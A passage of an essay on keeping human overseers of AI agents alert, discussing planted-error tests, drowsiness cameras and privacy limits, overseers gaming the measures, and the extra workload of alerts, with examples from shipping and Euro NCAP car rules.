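A single missed test is weak evidence that an overseer is tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Suppose an overseer misses 20 percent of planted errors when fresh and 40 percent when tired, and is tired in one turn out of ten. After one miss, the chance that she is tired rises from 10 percent to only 18 percent. This might justify a five-minute break, which disrupts little work, but not retraining.

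### Objections to monitoring overseers

Overseers may reasonably object to having a camera on their faces for hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

Employers could limit the intrusion by following the example of the EU's rules for drowsiness warnings. The warning systems must work without biometric information such as facial recognition, and they may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function. Similarly, an employer could use a camera that measures eyelids, deletes each image immediately and stores no record of who was drowsy. But this would make it harder to find the few people who lapse most. As a compromise, the system could show each overseer her own results and give the employer only the average. Pauses before irreversible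 actions don't require monitoring the overseer, which is a good reason to introduce them first.

Another objection is that people will learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If an employer rewarded long reviews, Ines could open a request and leave to make tea. Designers can prevent some tricks. On ships, holding down the reset button doesn't keep the alarm quiet, and only the captain can change the settings. Euro NCAP requires cars to alert the driver within ten seconds if certain obstructions, such as a hat, stop the camera from working.

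Planted events are harder to game, because the easiest way to pass is usually to notice the problem. Overseers could still learn to recognise the planted events, or stop the agent at every odd line, so the employer would have to vary the tests and count needless stops as well as misses. Keeping pay and promotion separate from the results would also help, since overseers would have less to gain from gaming the tests.

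The last objection is that alerts, questions and tests add work to a job that already strains people's attention. Five planted events a watch, at two minutes each, would take up ten minutes of Ines's afternoon, and false alarms could take longer. Some interruptions may help by breaking up the monotony, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment, but this supports a few well-timed interruptions rather than one every few minutes. Euro NCAP lets carmakers silence distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems. Ines's employer could similarly let her turn off the chime for minor alerts, while the agent continued to pause before every upload.
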